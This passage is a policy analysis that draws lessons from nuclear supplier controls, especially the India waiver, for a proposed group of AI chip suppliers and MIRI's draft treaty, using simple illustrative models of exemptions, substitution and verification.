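The draft also allows a party to use force if there is credible evidence that any state, inside or outside the treaty, is trying to build superintelligence. The party may sabotage the work with cyberattacks, seize chips or destroy them in a military attack. Except in an emergency, parties should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. They may not annex territory or change another country's government, and the council must review each action afterwards.

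MIRI justifies this severity by pointing to the NPT's record. In a note to the draft, it says the NPT limited the number of nuclear states, but the three non-parties got nuclear weapons anyway, as did North Korea after leaving. MIRI compares the danger of a single superintelligence to that of a mass thermonuclear exchange, so in its view a treaty that left out even a few capable states would fail. A state that withdrew would have to give a year's notice and, during that year, hand over or disable its large groups of chips and its chip-making equipment.

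The notes respond to some likely objections. One is that governments might prefer to begin with smaller steps that would let them stop AI development later. MIRI answers that the situation is already out of hand and may not become any clearer before it is too late, although its staff are also working on such options. Another is that inspectors might learn military or commercial secrets from the chips. MIRI replies that inspectors should have access only to what they need. This is more a goal than a method, since the draft leaves the choice of verification methods to the agency.

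The reply about smaller steps depends on how likely and how close superintelligence is. Someone who accepts the book's argument will find almost any trade restriction proportionate, while someone who sees a real but smaller danger could support Belfield's conditions and still reject this treaty, particularly its limits on ordinary chips.

The draft's provisions on force have a separate legal weakness. They rely on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and lawyers disagree about how far it allows a state to strike first. Training an AI model is not an armed attack in any usual sense. The parties could agree not to treat a strike against such training as aggression, but a non-party would not have agreed to this and could lawfully treat the strike as an act of war.

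## What the nuclear cases imply for a group of AI chip suppliers

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for ways to govern AI. Some propose controlling chips much as governments control uranium. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) compares chips with weapons material and cites the Nuclear Suppliers Group as a precedent. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes that the United States and its allies regulate their own AI companies, share the benefits, and restrict supplies to states that stay out. Belfield borrows from the NPT. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a longer MIRI version of the draft treaty, lists the Group among its precedents for refusing chips to non-parties.

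These authors mainly borrow the idea of controlling an input. The nuclear cases also give some evidence about what happens when an outsider refuses the condition and a supplier still wants to sell to that outsider. The inferences below from that evidence to chips are this report's own unless attributed to a named author.

### Which outsiders gave way

| Case | Who gave way | Other sellers | Value as a partner | Own industry |
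|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, Tarapur fuel, 1980–83 | France, which dropped its conditions | France, at American request | Considerable | Built its own reactors but imported enriched fuel |
| Argentina and Brazil, 1990–94 | Both states | Fewer after Germany changed its policy | Modest | Could enrich uranium but had little money |
| South Africa, 1989–91 | South Africa | Dealers in Europe | Low under apartheid | Made its own enriched uranium and six bombs |
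| India, 2005–08 | The suppliers | Few, and mainly Russia | Very high for the United States | Many reactors, too little uranium |
| Pakistan, from 2010 | China, which sold without an exemption | China | High for China | Own enrichment, imported power reactors |
| Israel, from 2007 | Nobody | Hardly relevant | High for the United States | No nuclear power stations |

The number of other sellers explains less than one might expect about whether a buyer accepts the suppliers' conditions. In 2005 India had few places to buy uranium and its reactors were running short, so the 1992 rule was probably hurting it more than ever, yet that was when the suppliers gave way. South Africa opened all its nuclear facilities to inspection even though it could make its own enriched uranium.

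Two other differences fit the cases better. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa no longer faced a threat that seemed to call for a bomb, while India and Pakistan did. Also, no major supplier wanted any of the first three countries as a partner badly enough to change or stretch the rules for it, as the United States did for India and China did for Pakistan. Substitutes mattered mainly because they let a state hold out longer. French, Chinese and Russian fuel kept Tarapur running for most of the 25 years between the American cut-off and the waiver.

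Six cases with overlapping causes cannot show how much each factor mattered. They also exclude states that accepted full inspection early and so never had a dispute. Miller makes the same point about sanctions.

### A simple model of the outsider's choice

A small model shows how these factors might combine. It is only an illustration, and all its numbers are invented.

Suppose the group's chips are worth S to a state outside the treaty. If the state refuses inspection, other sellers and its own factories can replace a share r of that supply. Keeping its AI work free from inspection is worth F to the state. It estimates a probability w that the group will eventually exempt it and sell it everything anyway.

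If the state accepts the condition, it gets S. If it refuses, it keeps F, and it gets either all of S (if an exemption comes) or only rS (if none does). So it accepts if S > F + wS + (1 − w)rS, which simplifies to:

(1 − r)(1 − w)S > F

| S | r | w | (1 − r)(1 − w)S | F | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.3 | 0 | 70 | 60 | Accepts |
| 100 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 56 | 60 | Refuses |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0 | 50 | 60 | Refuses |
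| 100 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 72 | 60 | Accepts |

With r at 0.3, the tipping point for w is about 14 per cent. The state reaches it once it believes it has a one-in-seven chance of getting an exemption, even if nobody has promised one.

Substitutes can also lead the state to refuse. Even with no hope of an exemption, it refuses once r passes 0.4. The rule itself can change r. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict export controls speed up the target's own chip industry, while very lax ones let the target evade them. A condition that works in its first year may therefore stop working later.

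India probably had more to lose from full inspection (F) than to gain from the group's supplies (S), so it would have refused full inspection even with no substitutes and no prospect of a waiver. The model matters more for states in Brazil's position, which have less to lose from inspection. When the group exempts another state, those states learn something about their own chances of a waiver (w).

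Suppliers can also try to lower F by making inspections less intrusive and to raise S by offering extra benefits. Scher and colleagues suggest offering security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.

### When a sale is worth more than the rule

Whether an exemption is likely depends on the suppliers. Suppose a sale is worth V to one of them, counting both the money and the political friendship. Breaking the rule would cost that supplier C, because other outsiders would then be less likely to accept inspection. But if there is a probability p that somebody else will make the sale anyway, the supplier can expect to prevent only part of this damage by refusing. It sells if:

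V > (1 − p)C

If V = 20 and C = 50, which are also invented figures, a supplier that trusts the others to refuse will refuse too. It will sell if it thinks the chance of another supplier selling is above 60 per cent.

On this measure, chips look easier to control than reactors. Belfield counts only five countries that would need to actively support the restriction, so p could be low as long as China has few chips to spare. But having few sellers does not help if the largest one wants an exemption. The United States led the campaign for the India waiver despite its own strict export law. A group that depends on one government is unlikely to stay stricter than that government for long.

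American interests in the chip trade already push in this direction. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan 2025), a Center for a New American Security report, recommends tailored AI partnerships with India and Brazil to draw both closer to the United States, and warns that relying too much on restrictions could alienate allies and encourage rival supply chains. According to the report, the May 2025 agreement with the United Arab Emirates included a plan to let the country import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. A buyer of that size has a high V, so it can reasonably expect a high w. The condition is therefore likely to be weakest for the outsiders whose membership would matter most.

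Chip companies add to the pressure, because they profit from each sale and bear little of the harm from weakening the rule. *GPS-Bench* (2026) includes a simulation of the dispute over American chip controls, in which AI agents played 13 actors, including governments, chipmakers and AI companies. Whenever an actor tried to persuade another across the US–China divide, it approached the American chip-seller and asked for looser limits. The actors were language models, so this illustrates a likely kind of lobbying but is not evidence about real governments.

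### One data centre or all of a state's computing

A chip suppliers' group would first have to decide how much of the buyer's computing to inspect. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* describes an existing US programme that approves individual data centre operators in advance if they meet strict compliance rules. The programme resembles item-specific safeguards, because approving one operator gives little information about computing elsewhere in the country.

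The substitution problem would probably be worse for chips than for uranium, since moving computing work between data centres is much easier than redesigning a fuel supply. Suppose a state has 20,000 domestically made chips, each as fast as an H100, and needs half of them for hospitals, banks and online services. It imports 10,000 inspected chips and moves those services onto them. Inspectors would find nothing wrong with how the imported chips were used, but the move would free 10,000 domestic chips. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, those could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about four months. Belfield gives 10²⁶ operations as the level at which governments have begun to ask for extra scrutiny.

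The 16-chip limit in the MIRI draft would also cover domestically made chips, and Scher and colleagues would have each party update its list of clusters every 90 days. The difficulty is finding undeclared clusters. They think intelligence services can probably find data centres with about 10,000 H100s, are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect detection to become quite difficult below 100.

A group that wanted a condition it could check might therefore start by requiring inspection of all of a buyer's large data centres, then lower the size threshold as inspection improved. This would cover the 10,000 chips in the example if they stayed together, but not if the state spread them over many small sites. It would still be a better starting point than inspecting only imported chips, which would leave out any chips the state made itself.

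### Old contracts and rented chips

Russia and China both relied for decades on the 1992 rule's open-ended exception for existing contracts. A chip group that copied the clause might exempt the Emirates' 500,000 chips a year for as long as that agreement lasted. The group would do better to list the exempt contracts at the start, with the number of chips and a last delivery date for each. Lantos wanted something similar for China's contract with Pakistan. The listed exemptions would also soon matter less, because companies replace AI chips every few years, whereas a reactor needs fuel for decades.

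Russia offered India floating power stations that would have supplied electricity without the transfer of a reactor, which is a rough precedent for renting out computing power. Some American writers now prefer renting chips to selling them for similar reasons. IFP, a Washington research organisation, recommends that the US government prioritise American-run cloud services for countries that are not close allies. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* argues that renting out chips in American data centres could bring in as much money as exporting them, with less risk. A supplier can also end a rental at once, whereas ending uranium exports to India would still leave it with the uranium it has stockpiled.

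For a suppliers' group, though, rented chips are another substitute. If outsiders can rent freely, r is high and they have little reason to accept inspection. The MIRI draft leaves rental open, though Scher and colleagues note that parties could ban non-parties from renting chips and even from using AI models online. Such a ban would make joining much more attractive, but it would also hurt many people who have nothing to do with dangerous AI work. A middle course would treat rental like the re-export of nuclear goods, requiring cloud companies to pass the original conditions on to their large customers.

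Customers might then split their work between companies. Ansari cites a calculation by RAND, an American research organisation, in which a developer hides a run of 5.8 × 10²³ operations by splitting it into 58 runs of 10²² each. Cloud companies would need to share information to notice this, much as nuclear suppliers tell one another when they refuse an export.

### Consensus or voting

When a suppliers' group decides by consensus, any member can block a change to its existing rules. In the Nuclear Suppliers Group, this protected the full-scope safeguards condition until September 2008 and has protected India's exemption since. The condition's protection was weak because none of the waiver's critics wanted to be the last to object.

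A chip group could use different voting rules for different decisions, such as requiring every member to agree before granting an exemption but letting a minority suspend one. A secret vote would protect a small country from blame for blocking something a large country wants, but it would also let a member block a decision without giving a reason.

Scher and colleagues propose an executive council that begins with only the United States and China, each with a veto. Sales of chip-making equipment, even between parties, would need the council's consensus. The council would have no small objectors to isolate. But the two governments could trade exemptions without a vote by the other parties. For example, Washington could accept one for Pakistan in return for one for India. The design relies on both governments fearing superintelligence more than they value their partners.

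### Exemption by name or by criteria

The India waiver named one state, and American chip policy has often sorted countries by name too. Proposals to use criteria instead do not always remove the favouritism. In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment published recommendations to base chip limits on a country's population, its use of AI and its "friendliness" to the United States. A government can do little to change its country's population, and Washington would decide which countries count as friendly.

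If suppliers publish no criteria, outsiders cannot tell what would earn them access. Just Security, a law and policy site, describes American chip licensing as largely controlled by one official, with no published criteria and months of delays. It also reports that Indian technology companies are looking for ways to depend less on the United States. Such uncertainty can raise both r and w, because a state that sees others getting special deals has reason to hope for its own.

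If suppliers exempt small quantities of chips from licensing, they don't have to judge which states deserve an exemption. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule let an Indian company import up to 1,700 H100s' worth of chips a year without a licence, according to the Takshashila Institution's *Do the AI Diffusion Rules mean India cannot get more than 50,000* (2025). Small users get what they need and have no reason to lobby for more. Sellers would still have to check that many small orders were not going to one large user.

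General criteria would also make the group easier to defend. SIPRI distinguishes export controls, which traditionally apply to every recipient, from sanctions, which aim to change the behaviour of one target. A condition that any state can meet belongs with export controls, whereas a list of friendly states looks more like a sanction to the states left off it. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* mentions complaints about the idea that some countries had to stay at least a generation behind in chips.

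The criteria would carry more weight if buyers helped to write them. The Takshashila Institution's *Should the US Sell Advanced GPUs to China?* (2026) points out that countries such as India are affected by the American argument over chips but have no say in it. Nuclear suppliers never settled the same complaint. *Non-Proliferation, Nuclear Technology and Peaceful Uses* (Maletta, Bromley and Brockmann, 2025) describes three UN resolutions on access to peaceful technology, which passed with growing support between 2021 and 2024 and gave developing states a new forum for criticising export controls. China submitted them although it belongs to the Group. Consulting buyers would slow a chip group down, and some buyers would try to weaken the condition, but consultation is easier before any particular state's access is at stake.

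### A written end to any exemption

The India waiver has no expiry date and no automatic penalty for a nuclear test. A group of chip suppliers could include both in its own waivers, but a penalty for a specific breach would be harder to apply than in the nuclear case. Seismographs can detect a nuclear explosion from thousands of kilometres away, but a data centre carrying out a forbidden training run may look like any other busy data centre. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), which examines how such agreements should end, lists verifiability among the qualities an exit condition needs.

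An exemption would therefore be safer if it lapsed on a fixed date unless the members renewed it. Scher and colleagues propose a similar rule for urgent changes to the technical limits. The head of the agency can make a change at once, but it lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it, and any council member can veto it. If a chip group used the same rule for exemptions, the exempted state's supporters would have to persuade all the other members again at each renewal.

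The disadvantage is that an exempted state would know its supply might stop. It could invest in making its own chips, as India built up a fuel reserve when its supplies were uncertain. A term of two or three years, with published conditions for renewal, might reduce that worry without giving up the suppliers' leverage.

### Where chips differ from uranium

Hatz argues that comparing nuclear technology with AI can be useful even where they differ, because it can show that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. Some of the differences help the chip suppliers.

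India could wait decades for access to foreign uranium because uranium keeps its value. Chips age, so a state that waits five years for an exemption may have fallen well behind by then. In the model, a state that sees a 20 per cent chance of an exemption, but expects to lose half the benefit through delay, acts as if it had a 10 per cent chance of an immediate one and accepts the condition. But old chips also become more useful as methods improve. Egan reports that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability halves about every eight months. If that continued for four years, a fixed stock of chips could do what had once taken 64 times as many. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests having experts regularly revise the limits for this reason.

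**Models can be copied.** A copied model works as soon as someone runs it, whereas a stolen bomb design is of little use without plutonium. Developers can also train a cheaper model on the answers of a better one, and some companies publish their models for anyone to download. All of this makes the group's chips less valuable to an outsider. The United States has also tried controlling models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that the government required a licence before Anthropic could give any foreigner its Mythos and Fable models. On 26 June it exempted certain trusted partners from the requirement for the more specialised of the two, which extended the problem of exemptions by name to models.

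**The strongest outsider, China, makes chips.** By 1992 most of the main nuclear exporters were in the Group or about to adopt its condition. If a chip group formed without China, its main target would also be the obvious substitute supplier for everyone else once China had chips to spare. Egan puts China's main state chip fund at close to $100 billion. If China joined, r would fall sharply for all the remaining outsiders, so its decision probably matters more than any clause in the group's rules.

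There is little sign that China would join such a group soon. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and both saw a benefit in stopping other countries from getting nuclear weapons. They think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what a stable balance would be. In the *GPS-Bench* simulation, the agents formed 77 coalitions, and none included both American and Chinese members.

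Taiwan would be a further difficulty, because China claims it as its own territory. Scher and colleagues point to the IAEA's inspections of Taiwan's nuclear plants as a precedent. The IAEA conducts them under an agreement with Taiwan and the United States, although Taiwan is not a party to the NPT.

**No AI inspectorate exists.** In 1992 the nuclear suppliers could ask for a safeguards agreement because the IAEA had been inspecting nuclear plants for decades. A group of chip suppliers would have no equivalent to ask for. Ansari assesses 20 technical methods of monitoring and controlling chips and finds that those a treaty would need most are the least developed. Meters built into chips, for example, might take between 18 months and four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. Ansari estimates that the concentration of chip-making, which gives suppliers their leverage,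 might last until sometime between 2032 and 2036.

Inspectors could begin sooner with simpler methods, such as visiting data centres and measuring their electricity use. Baker, another author in Hatz's review, thinks that with enough preparation, verification could become about as manageable as it was in nuclear arms control. But some technical controls would make the condition harder to accept. Ansari notes that the IAEA cannot switch off a country's reactors from abroad, and expects importing states to resist chips that a foreign government could disable. In the model, the ability to disable chips from abroad raises F.

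### Could a conditional exemption be the better outcome?

Defenders of the India waiver can point to results. The Carnegie Endowment argued in 2023 that the non-proliferation regime had survived the deal and that relations between the United States and India had improved dramatically. Inspectors also gained access to Indian reactors previously closed to them. If India was never going to accept full inspection, refusing the waiver would have achieved none of this.

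A similar argument could apply to chips, and the model gives it some support as long as the exemption has a price. Suppose an exempted state has to give up freedom worth G, perhaps by opening most of its data centres. Waiting for an exemption is then less attractive, and the state accepts the full condition if:

(1 − r)(1 − w)S + wG > F

With S = 100, r = 0.3, F = 60 and w = 0.2 as before, the state refused when an exemption demanded nothing of it (G = 0). If G is 30, the left side rises from 56 to 62 and the state accepts. The tipping point for w rises from about 14 to 25 per cent, so an exemption weakens the rule less when it demands more of the state.

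India gave up fairly little for its exemption, since most of what it offered was already its policy. An exemption can also encourage other suppliers to make their own exceptions, as the waiver probably did with China.

Exempting states that would never accept full inspection also gives every outsider a reason to claim that it never would. India's claim was believable because it had refused full inspection for 34 years after its first nuclear test. A new group of chip suppliers would have no such record to judge by, and AI is moving too fast for the group to wait for one.

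The value of partial inspection also depends on the danger. If the main worry is that many people will misuse fairly ordinary AI systems, inspecting three-quarters of a country's computing should remove a good part of the risk. If the worry is that a single project will build superintelligence, as MIRI believes, that project would move to the uninspected quarter. India's nuclear arsenal is still growing even though about three-quarters of its reactor capacity is under inspection. An exemption on those terms might be acceptable if the danger is widespread misuse, but it would defeat the purpose of a treaty to prevent superintelligence.
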